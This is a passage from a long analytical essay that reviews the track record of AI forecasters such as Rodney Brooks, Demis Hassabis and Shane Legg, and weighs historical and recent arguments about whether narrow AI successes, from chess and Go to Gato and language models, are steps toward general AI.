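Brooks did far better than the car makers who promised fleets by 2021, but his scoring rules helped him. "No earlier than 2028" counts as correct if the event happens in 2028 or later, or never. He now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them "not wrong". His "by" forecasts were riskier, and he has done worse on them. The tourist flights he predicted didn't happen, and he thinks his forecast that a city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031 is in grave danger of failing.

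The 2032 taxi forecast is the most disputable. Early in 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that resemble what he said would take much longer but differ from what companies had promised. He wants to count such cases as accurate predictions, and his first example is Waymo, because it uses remote helpers. He has a point about the technology, but he was too pessimistic about the service, since passengers in San Francisco can already ride across the city with nobody in the driver's seat, years before 2032.

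He may also have been hasty about the 50 cities. In July he expected Waymo to reach ten major cities in 2026 and saw no way for it to reach 50 in 2027. By its own count, Waymo grew from five cities to 15 in the first eleven months of 2026, and another tripling would bring it to 45. Reaching 50 is therefore more plausible than he thought, but he will probably still be right, especially since Waymo pulled back from freeway driving in May after several safety incidents.

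His forecasts about AI are harder to grade. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts LLMs as that thing, though he admits that he had no idea in 2018 that it would be them. But LLMs are deep networks, so if "beyond deep learning" means a different method, nothing has met the forecast yet.

Brooks acknowledges other misses, including how fast SpaceX would scale up its Falcon 9 rocket, which went from 46 launches to 582 in eight years, or about 38% growth a year. His main theme is that deployment is slow, but in this case he underestimated how fast hardware could be deployed.

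### Famous forecasters are not a random sample

People remember Kokotajlo's scenario because it turned out well. If 200 people each wrote a detailed scenario with a 2% chance of doing that well, about four of them would look prescient five years later, even if none had any special insight. Kokotajlo's published reasoning makes pure luck a less likely explanation, though he says he was lucky to get the exact years right.

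Enthusiasts who did badly are less famous for their forecasts. Kokotajlo mentions that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a few others at Anthropic and OpenAI were too optimistic about AGI arriving by now. Their forecasts don't get a line-by-line review every January. Sceptics benefit from selection too. Brooks says that at the end of 2017 he almost predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, and readers wouldn't otherwise know this, because he wisely left out the forecast on a subject he knew little about.

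Critics also choose which forecasts to bring up. The car makers' promises are easy to find because Brooks and others collected them, and "hitting a wall" is an easy phrase to mock. Williams writes that the forecasting record on capabilities seems to favour "the crazy AI people", and he cites Kokotajlo's scenario and the olympiad question as examples.

The tournament is the best evidence of the three because the organizers recorded the forecasts before anyone knew the answers. But only a few of its resolved questions were about AI, and its participants were not divided into enthusiasts and sceptics.

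### Capability and deployment

With those limits in mind, the people who expected fast progress in language, mathematics and programming have clearly done better than those who didn't. The main exceptions are the people who thought AGI would already be here. Even the experts in the tournament underestimated progress in these three areas.

Predictions about deployment have a more mixed record. The sceptics were right about the dates for driverless cars and about radiologists' jobs. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks explains such delays by separating the speeds of research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change. He thinks a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that even software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread, and that reshaping the economy takes more than 50. People go wrong when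 they assume that these later stages will move as quickly as laboratory results, which may improve every six months.

ChatGPT is a problem for the 20-year rule because it spread to hundreds of millions of people in under three years. Its users already had phones and computers, and they didn't need a regulator's approval or have to reorganize a workplace. Brooks could reply that he has in mind rebuilding a business around a chatbot, which is much harder and slower than trying one. That seems right, but then "deployment is slow" is too broad. Deployment is slow when somebody has to build machinery, take on legal liability or change how an organization works.

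Robotics is an exception to the pattern, in the sceptics' favour. Brooks said in 2018 that a robot able to find its way around almost any cluttered home would not be demonstrated, even in a laboratory, before 2026. In July 2026 he still knew of no such demonstration, so the sceptic was right about a capability and not only about deployment. The subject of a forecast therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is about capability or deployment. Optimists have done best on tasks carried out entirely on a computer, while sceptics have done best on those that involve the physical world.

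### Forecasts still to be judged

The biggest disagreement is about whether present methods can lead to AGI at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* splits this into two questions, whether larger models will keep getting more capable and whether the abilities they gain will add up to general intelligence. Someone can expect the first without expecting the second.

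In the best-known survey on this, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented this as a finding about language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

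The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. They chose which topics to answer questions on (for example, 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI), so the 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people. Few of them can have seen the leading laboratories' unreleased work. They also answered before the olympiad gold medals and the proofs of 2026, and nobody knows how many would answer the same way now.

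The survey respondents' prediction has no deadline, and "current approaches" has no clear boundary. If a language model trained to reason, equipped with Lean and running as 10,000 agents became AGI, half the respondents might call it scaling and the other half a new approach. The survey is good evidence of what many researchers believed in early 2025, but it will be hard to judge whether they were right.

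Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has repeatedly moved his predicted date for AGI earlier. In January 2026 he said that AGI was five to ten years away (2031 to 2036) and that today's systems were "nowhere near" it. By May his estimate was 2030, give or take a year. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compares the two statements and agrees with the January one. By October Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The middle of his range had moved about four and a half years closer in nine months.

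Changing a forecast is reasonable when the evidence changes, and in those months it changed a lot. But Hassabis has acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and the public. The fairest way to score him will be to grade each forecast separately rather than judge him by his most accurate one.

Demis Hassabis sets a high standard for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. In January he also included physical skill. If he still does, his forecast and Brooks's can't both be right, because Brooks expects deployed robots' dexterity to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond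 2036.

Shane Legg has been much steadier. In 2023 he repeated his 2011 forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. He said he wouldn't be surprised if it didn't happen. In December 2025 he gave the same odds for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and expected full AGI three to six years after that (The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). In November 2026 he raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

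Legg has also proposed a way to tell whether general AI has arrived. A system would have to pass tests of all the typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it would have to search for months without finding a weakness. The test is demanding, but outsiders could run it.

Marcus has now also made a dated forecast, that there will be no AGI this decade by the definition Hassabis gave in January. Another question in the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will barely separate the two groups, because the superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and the experts 91%.

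## Why might a narrow success be no step toward general AI?

Someone can accept that AlphaGo plays superb Go and still deny that it brought general AI any closer. Sceptics have offered several reasons for denying such progress since the 1960s. Some argue that early progress on a problem reveals little about how hard the rest will be. Others think people misread what a machine's skill means, or that deep learning is the wrong kind of method. Most of these critics had in mind programs that did one thing, and some of their arguments are much weaker against LLMs.

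### Bar-Hillel and the first step

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, took up machine translation in 1951, and at first the field did well. By 1952 researchers had worked out by hand what a program would produce if it did little more than look up each Russian word in a dictionary. An English-speaking expert in the subject could usually make sense of the result with a lot of effort. But in *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) argued that the field had reached an impasse. Human translators use what they know about the world to decide what an ambiguous phrase means. For instance, the grammar of "slow neutrons and protons" doesn't settle whether the protons are slow too, but a physicist can usually tell.

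Bar-Hillel called the general mistake "the fallacy of the first step". As Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) explains it, getting a machine to do something badly is usually much easier than getting it from there to doing the thing well. People who commit the fallacy reason roughly like this:

- A program can now do part of a task that no program could do before.
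- The rest of the task is more of the same.
- So with more work, programs will do the whole task.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the early success supports only the first. Translation researchers had solved many problems in their first few years, and Bar-Hillel thought these were the easiest ones.

A result that is nearly good enough can also be worse than nothing. Bar-Hillel imagined a hundred scientists who all want to read the same page. If a human translator spends two hours on it, each scientist can then read it in six minutes. A clumsy machine translation takes each of them twelve minutes, so it saves two hours of translating but adds ten hours of reading.

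His other example was chess. If a computer plays its first six or seven moves well, nobody can conclude that it will play the rest of the game well. He was due to say this at a conference in 1967, but the day before his talk, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a strong new chess program by Richard Greenblatt. Bar-Hillel told the audience that he seemed to have been wrong. He later played the program himself at MIT. It made sound textbook moves, each within a second or so, until he deliberately chose a tenth move that no expert would recommend. The program then took a minute and a half to reply and made a terrible blunder.

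Bar-Hillel was right about that program, but computers later beat the world chess champion. The fallacy is a mistake in reasoning, so someone can commit it and still reach a true conclusion.

Bar-Hillel's forecast about translation went well beyond what his argument supported. He called complete automation "wholly utopian" because he thought computers could not conceivably have a translator's background knowledge. LLMs now translate scientific prose fluently, using knowledge they picked up from text. He had dismissed the use of learning machines for translation as premature at best. His prediction that the field probably wouldn't escape its impasse without "a radical change in the whole approach" held up better, since the approach did change radically.

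### The monkey and the moon

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, thought that all of AI had the same problem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, described a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In 1956, for example, a program at Los Alamos played legal but poor chess on a board of six squares by six. Nine years later, he wrote, the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full-sized board. The designer of a program that proved simple theorems in geometry had written in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. They weren't. (The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 63 years after that deadline, by a completely different method.)

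Dreyfus later adopted Bar-Hillel's phrase. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his description of the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" with AI at the far end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

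A monkey that climbs a tree does get closer to the moon. If the tree is 20 metres tall, the monkey covers about one part in 19 million of the distance. It could keep improving by finding taller trees, but the tallest are only a little over 100 metres, and nothing it learns about branches will help it build a rocket. A measurement can therefore improve year after year even if the method can never reach the goal.

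The analogy of a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon doesn't show that the goal is out of reach, since people have landed on the moon. It also assumes that the current method will stop short of the goal, which is the point in dispute about AI. Everyone knows that trees stop growing long before they reach the moon, but nobody knows in advance where a new AI method will stop improving. To show that deep learning has a similar limit, a critic needs separate evidence, such as a kind of problem on which larger and better-trained networks keep failing for the same reason. Without that evidence, the analogy is a good argument against the claim that success is guaranteed, but a poor one against the claim that it has become more likely.

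### Papert's reply

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that digital computers could handle only two of them. He thought significant progress in the other two would require an entirely different sort of computer, more like the brain.

Papert (1968) replied furiously to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. His main complaint was that when one way of programming a task failed, Dreyfus concluded that every way would fail. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking the entries one by one, and decided that this would take too long. But if the list is alphabetical, a program can check the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the item, and repeat. For a million entries, that takes about 20 checks.

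Papert also objected to asking whether computers can play chess, "yes or no". Some computers can play to some degree, so a sensible critic would ask how well, and on how large a machine. He complained that Dreyfus considered no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Even if the computers of the 1950s had failed because they were too small, one with a thousand or a million times their capacity might succeed.

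Chess was Papert's best example. In 1965 Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and had emphasized that one program lost to a ten-year-old novice. Papert then arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's program, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

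The sentence was indeed in the present tense. But Dreyfus had also used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that AI was close to a permanent limit. Papert pointed out that if Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, then this sort of evidence was unreliable. If it wasn't significant because it hadn't become world champion, then Dreyfus's "limit" lay beyond what most people can do, and AI researchers had plenty of room to work in.

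Papert was clearly right about chess. Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world champion largely by searching an enormous number of positions, so the size of the machine mattered as much as he had suspected. But his reply was about whether computers could play chess, and being right about that didn't make chess a step toward other abilities, such as translating Russian, which Deep Blue couldn't do.

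### Three more mistakes

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists the first-step fallacy as one of four common mistakes about AI. One of her examples is a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". At least one of her colleagues separates narrow from general intelligence less firmly. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a workshop report by Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), records that David Krakauer, the institute's president, was more willing than other speakers to call a system intelligent for being competent in a narrow domain. He may be right, but a chess program could have some intelligence without being a step toward general intelligence.

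Another mistake is to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", but that describes its difficulty for people. Gary Marcus suggested charades as a game that is easy for people and much harder than Go for AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec had observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers far more easily than a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought that evolution had spent so long perfecting our senses and movements that they feel effortless, while deliberate reasoning is a recent and thin addition. If so, a machine that beats a Go champion may have solved the easier problem.

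Moravec's observation still describes robots fairly well, but it is a generalization from experience and now has some large exceptions. Mitchell listed "carrying on a conversation" among the things that people do without much thought and that are hardest for machines, but ChatGPT, released the following year, could do it.

One mistake is to treat the name of a program as evidence of what it can do. Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonic" for such names in 1976. He criticized programmers who label part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believe that it understands. He advised them to call it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anybody. Mitchell finds the same habit in publicity and in the names of benchmarks. For example, an IBM executive said that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. When programs outscored people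 on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension", headlines said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only a very limited kind of reading, and programs could often score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

McDermott's advice is good, but a flattering name doesn't show that a program lacks the ability it names. A program that understands something would still understand it if it were called G0034. Unflattering descriptions can mislead people too. "Text predictor" accurately describes how an LLM's training began, but it makes it sound impossible for an LLM to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

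The remaining fallacy Mitchell describes is that intelligence is all in the brain. Geoffrey Hinton once reasoned that the brain has trillions of connections and the largest networks had only billions, so the networks were "a few orders of magnitude off" and the hardware people would close the gap. Mitchell replies that human thinking seems to depend on the body, the emotions and social life, and that it isn't clear anyone can separate these from intelligence. If so, a bigger network might still lack common sense.

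The research she cites is about people. It may show how humans come to think abstractly, but it doesn't show that other systems couldn't do so another way. Systems without bodies have now done some of the most abstract thinking there is, in mathematics, so a body isn't necessary for that. But their success in mathematics is much weaker evidence that a system without a body can know what will happen when someone pulls the bottom plate out of a stack.

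### Can developers buy skill?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task can be misleading because developers who know the task in advance can give a system as much skill at it as they like. They can build in their own knowledge of the task or supply a vast number of examples. Neither makes the system better at tasks its developers didn't prepare it for.

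In his extreme example, a program stores a huge table of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it makes the move stored for the most similar one in the table. With enough entries, it could master any game for which its developers can generate unlimited data. But enlarging the table never improves its ability to deal with anything new.

OpenAI Five, a deep learning system that played the video game Dota 2, is a real example. It learned from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, and OpenAI called it "a step towards advanced AI systems" that could handle the complexity of the real world. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

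Chess skill does say something about a person's intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn other things. Chess programs turned out not to need any such ability. As Chollet puts it, "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". His argument runs as follows:

- A system's skill at a known task may come from built-in knowledge, from a great deal of practice or from an ability to learn efficiently.
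- The score alone doesn't reveal which.
- Only the ability to learn efficiently carries over to unfamiliar tasks.
- So a high score alone is not evidence of general intelligence.

Two hypothetical programs, A and B, play a new card game and win 90% of their games against the same opponents, so they score the same on a benchmark. But A practised on ten million games and B on 1,000. If somebody invents another card game, each program will need as much practice as before. The difference in practice hardly matters if the programs can play against themselves at high speed. If they have to practise with people, at one minute a game, B will be ready in about 17 hours and A in about 19 years. Most jobs are more like the second case, because nobody can run a hospital or a negotiation ten million times.

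B's small number could also be misleading. Its makers may have been card experts who wrote most of the winning strategy into the program, in which case it may do badly at the next game. This is why Chollet wants to test systems on tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Very roughly, his formula divides how far a task goes beyond what the system has already met by the built-in knowledge and experience the system used to master it, then averages the result over a range of tasks. At the Santa Fe workshop, Daniel Dennett similarly described intelligence as knowing what to do "when you don't know what to do".

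This fits one ordinary use of the word "intelligence". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that people are more likely to call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing a lot of facts. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a mostly sympathetic discussion of Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Efficient learning is also hard to measure. Aguilera Briones warns that a test built from one kind of puzzle may measure a knack for those puzzles.

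Chollet's argument also matters less under the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is about paid work. If developers can pay for the training needed to make systems skilled at most jobs, those systems could meet the definition even if Chollet would consider them rather unintelligent.

### Fitting functions

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks the successes of deep learning in the 2010s revealed more about the tasks than about the networks. He describes training as fitting a function, a rule for turning inputs into outputs, to a set of examples. AI researchers had expected that recognizing a dog in a photograph would require a program to represent knowledge about dogs and reason with it. But a fitted function was often good enough, so the task was simpler than they had thought.

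A fitted function may still lack what Darwiche calls a model, a representation of how the thing works. He imagines a device in which someone blows air into a balloon and the balloon lifts a lever. An engineer can repeatedly record the amount of air and the height of the lever, then fit a curve that predicts the height from the amount of air very accurately. But the curve can't predict what happens if somebody pinches the balloon. A person who knows that the air pushes out the rubber and the rubber pushes up the lever can work that out without having seen it happen.

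Good predictions in familiar conditions therefore don't show that a system could cope with unfamiliar ones. Darwiche also doubted that the tasks neural networks had mastered required human-level intelligence. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: eagles see better than any machine but have never built a telescope. When people objected that no animal plays Go, he replied that AlphaGo was not simply a neural network, since it also relied on decades-old search methods.

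He allowed that fitted functions might approximate higher-level thinking too, and he wanted researchers to combine functions with models rather than choose between them.

The best reply is that a function can contain a model. Suppose the training data include balloons that people have pinched, punctured and heated, along with levers of many lengths. Memorizing every combination would take far more room than representing how air, rubber and levers behave, so training may lead a large enough network to learn something like the mechanism. This doesn't prove that any particular network has learned it, but "it only fits a function" can't settle the matter, because the phrase describes how the system learned without specifying what it learned. The combination that Darwiche recommended has also done well since then, for example when LLMs work with Lean.

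### Not one step?

Erik Larson, an AI entrepreneur and writer, argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* that success with narrow applications "gets us not one step closer to general intelligence" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*). He reasons that human and machine intelligence seem radically different, and that nobody has any idea how to solve the central mystery of intelligence.

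This argument needs another premise, that general intelligence has to work the way human intelligence does. Aeroplanes fly very differently from birds, and an engineer who perfected the propeller was closer to flight even though no bird has one. Larson could fairly answer that flight is easy to recognize and intelligence isn't. But then he also can't be sure that machines are getting no closer to general intelligence.

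"Not one step" is also a strong claim, because a single exception refutes it. AlexNet could only sort photographs into categories, but its success persuaded researchers and companies to put far more effort and money into deep learning. If deep learning, or something built on it, ever leads to general AI, then AlexNet was a step toward it. Larson's claim holds only if that never happens, so it can't be used to argue that it never will. Bar-Hillel's more modest claim, that a first step doesn't guarantee a last one, doesn't have this problem.

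### Which arguments still apply to language models?

In 1984 the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. When Scientific American's columnist asked him years later what had gone wrong, he explained that a program for one specialized task can't easily be adapted to another. That was true of Deep Blue, the expert systems of the 1980s and most deep networks before 2020. LLMs are mostly an exception, since they can already attempt work in all three professions without being rebuilt.

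Much of Dreyfus's case against AI doesn't apply to large language models (LLMs). *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) attacked the assumptions that the mind follows formal rules, that people can write down all knowledge as such rules, and that the world is a collection of separate facts. The people who train a neural network needn't assume any of this, because they don't write its rules. Dreyfus accepted that someone could in principle build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like a human's, and that a computer could simulate a network of neurons without using the sort of program he was criticizing. A later essay by Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two rival camps in AI, one that manipulated symbols by logic and one that modelled the brain and studied learning. LLMs descend from the second camp. Dreyfus also argued that people find their way through a situation partly by having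 a body with needs and skills, and that argument still applies to LLMs.

The first-step fallacy applies to any system, however broad. Someone who argues that an LLM can prove theorems, so it will soon be able to run a company, assumes that running a company requires only more of the same kind of progress. That might be true, but a computer can check each attempted proof within hours, while a company may take years to find out that a decision was bad.

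Shortcuts are also still a problem. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) criticizes researchers who treat an LLM's successes on grammar tests as proof of what networks can do but excuse its failures as flaws in today's technology. A success proves something only if the test can distinguish real grammatical knowledge from a trick, and the paper argues that BLiMP, a widely used set of grammar tests, has many weaknesses. This is a fair objection to a multiple-choice score, but it is much weaker against a proof of a previously unsolved problem, because no pattern in the question gives the answer away.

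Chollet's argument is the hardest to apply. An LLM shown three examples of an invented code may work out the rule and decode a fourth. This would be very efficient if the LLM had learned the skill from those three examples alone, but it had already trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and some of that text was probably about codes. Chollet's formula counts this training whether it is called "built-in knowledge" or "experience". The LLM's efficiency therefore depends on how much of the training was relevant to the task, which may have been a great deal for a common sort of code and very little for a really new kind of puzzle.

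Chollet compared the deep networks of 2019 to his lookup table, but left open the possibility that later ones would generalize better. He created the first ARC puzzles to test this. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on their latest successor, in one set-up, is hard to explain if the model works like a lookup table. For most other tasks, people outside the laboratories can't tell how much of a model's skill comes from training on similar examples, because they can't see the training data.

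## Why might narrow successes add up to general AI?

A long run of successes in different fields might be evidence of progress toward general intelligence, even if each one alone proves little. Researchers sympathetic to this view point out that much the same method keeps working in new fields, and that training a system on one task sometimes makes it better at others. Some think almost every kind of mental work can be done through language, so a good enough language model would be general AI. A more practical argument is that AI that writes code can speed up AI research.

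### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem, and by a wide margin.

Sutton, a computer scientist, finds the same pattern in several fields. Researchers who want results within a few years put their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helps for a while. Meanwhile computing gets exponentially cheaper, and a simpler method that can use the extra power overtakes theirs. He names two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power: search, in which a program tries huge numbers of possibilities, and learning.

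Deep Blue won at chess by searching very deeply, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Deep search also succeeded in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers used to program their systems to look for edges and simple shapes, until deep networks with far fewer built-in assumptions did much better.

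Sutton was giving advice about how to do research, not predicting AGI. To get from his history to general AI, someone has to reason roughly like this:

- In several very different fields, general methods have beaten methods designed for the field.
- The fields have little in common, so the general methods probably don't depend on a peculiarity of any of them.
- So the same methods will probably work in the fields that machines haven't mastered yet.

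Arguing from success in several fields, including speech, is much better than arguing from chess alone, because a trick that worked only for board games would have failed on speech. But this argument assumes that those fields are a fair sample of everything people use their minds for.

Narayanan and Kapoor deny this in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* Chess and Go have fixed rules and a winner, and there is a right answer to whether a photograph shows a dog. (They list natural language processing among Sutton's fields, though his essay discusses speech recognition.) Other work is less clearly defined, and they mention a study of data scientists working on car financing who struggled even to define what their model should predict. A lender might want customers who repay on time, customers who borrow again or customers who pay the most interest, and more computing power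 won't settle which of these the model should predict.

They also point to predictions about people, such as who will commit a crime or do a job well. Even the best models are not very accurate at this, and complex ones have trouble beating logistic regression, as they did in predicting civil wars. That is a good reason not to buy such a model, but a weaker argument about general intelligence. If nobody can predict which employee will do well, failing to do so doesn't make a machine less intelligent than a person.

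LLMs have weakened the objection further. Conversations and essays have no single right answer, yet learning on a huge scale worked there too, once developers found a substitute, such as human ratings. The objection still applies to work in which people can't agree on what a good result is, or learn only years later whether they got one. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's lesson "keeps winning" but asks which problems are enough like search and learning for it to hold, and nobody knows the answer.

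The bitter lesson is about methods, so even if the boundary turned out to be very wide, a general method could still produce many narrow systems. AlphaZero, for instance, used a single method but produced a separate network for each game. For successes to add up inside one system, learning one task has to help with another.

### How to test for transfer

DeepMind tested this idea directly in 2022 with Gato, a single network with about 1.2 billion weights. Gato could play Atari games, control simulated robots, stack blocks with a real robot arm, caption photographs and chat a little. Its developers converted words, images, button presses and arm movements into one common format and trained the network to predict the next item in recordings of experts at work. According to *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 simulated control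 tasks.

That is impressive breadth, but Gato had been trained on all of those tasks, so the score doesn't show that any of them helped with the others. To find out, the researchers removed four tasks from the training data and prepared four versions of a smaller Gato. One was trained on all the remaining data, one only on tasks of the same kind as the missing one, one only on text and images, and one had no earlier training. Each version was then given the same limited number of demonstrations of the missing task.

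Comparing these versions separates two easily confused effects. If the version trained on similar tasks beats the untrained one, training on similar tasks helps. If the version trained on everything does better still, the unrelated tasks helped too, which is the result that matters most for general AI.

| Missing task | Did similar tasks help? | Did adding unrelated data help further? |
|---|---|---|
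| Swinging a pole upright on a moving cart | Yes | Yes |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Yes | Yes, by a smaller amount |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Yes, almost to the maximum score | No visible benefit |
| Atari boxing | No | No. The untrained version did best |

Training on text and images alone didn't help with the pole task and made performance on the robot arm task worse. It did help with the apple task, perhaps because the 3D world looks a bit like a photograph. The researchers suspect that the boxing game gained nothing because its images look so different from the rest of the data.

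Gato's developers also tested the full-sized model on a new task with a real robot arm. Gato had learned to stack a red block on a blue one, and now it had to stack blue on green. After 500 demonstrations, which took under three hours to record, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. But Gato already knew how to stack blocks, and its developers had also mixed in some simulated demonstrations of the new task. The result is therefore better evidence that a robot benefits from practice on a similar task than that it benefits from learning to caption photographs.

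Gato's breadth also made it worse at Atari. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44 games, while Gato did so at 23. The researchers thought a bigger Gato might catch up, but they had kept it small so that it could control the robot in real time. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from learning its tasks together. A likely reason, given in *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025), is that this kind of training works only if the recordings from different tasks share patterns that generalize.

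Later developers started from a model that had already learned a lot from text and images. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one such system, GEA, which its developers trained further on robot control, navigation, video games and the use of computer screens. In a simulated home, GEA picked up the right object 83% of the time in scenes it had never seen. It beat a specialist model that had learned by trial and error with access to the simulator's exact data about the scene. GEA also beat or nearly matched specialist models on many other tests.

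So a broad system no longer has to be worse than a narrow one, as Gato was at Atari. But GEA and the specialist differed in many ways, so the 83% doesn't show how much video games, text or its bigger network each helped GEA.

Experiments on language models can give clearer evidence of transfer. Researchers at the evaluator METR, which publishes research updates in its *Notes*, worked with four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained the models on a small number of examples that required following instructions about that reasoning, then tested them on different tasks. The share of instructions the models followed rose from 2.9% to 8.8% on average. The skill transferred, but the models still failed to follow more than 90% of the instructions, and following instructions in one task is closely related to following them in another.

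### Language as a gateway

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that language models are general because users can describe tasks that nobody planned for. For example, a user can ask for "equiantonyms", their term for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, even though no engineer trained a model to find them. By this standard, Gato would be narrow however many tasks it learned, because its engineers chose them all.

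In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig counted five ways in which large language models were general: the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of data they handled, the languages they used, and their ability to learn a new task from the user's instructions. The argument depends mostly on the last, because a model that learns from instructions can at least attempt any task that someone can put into words, not just those on a list it was trained on. As an example of transfer, they reported that large models could translate between pairs of languages for which they had seen no example translations.

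Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models of 2023 made up court cases and got simple sums wrong. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was slow and unreliable. They expected later models to be better but considered the 2023 models already general.

The comparison is a little too kind to the models. ENIAC was general in a precise sense, since with enough time and memory it could have carried out any calculation that a modern computer can. Nobody had a similar guarantee for a language model. If a 2023 model got a problem wrong, leaving it to run for longer usually didn't help. (Models that reason at length before answering have since made the comparison more apt.)

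Their reply to people who say that neural networks can't reason has a similar gap. They note that a network can learn to approximate any function a computer can calculate, given examples of its inputs and outputs. But even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. For any cipher, some set of weights would decode it, but if training on a few million coded messages reliably found those weights, no cipher would be safe.

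The essay is more useful where it separates criticisms of how a machine is built from predictions about what it can do. Some critics say that a machine isn't intelligent unless it is built in a certain way, for example with explicit symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject this because they don't think a machine's construction should matter if it passes a good test. Other critics predict that machines of a certain type will fail the test, and those critics are wrong if the machines pass.

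The argument then depends on good tests, and the essay is more cautious on this point than its title. A person who passes a law exam can usually do many related things, but a model's developers may have trained it on just that type of question. The essay also limits its claim to tasks with measurable results that people can set and answer in words. This excludes manual labour, which the essay acknowledges was still a major challenge, and probably the car lender's problem as well.

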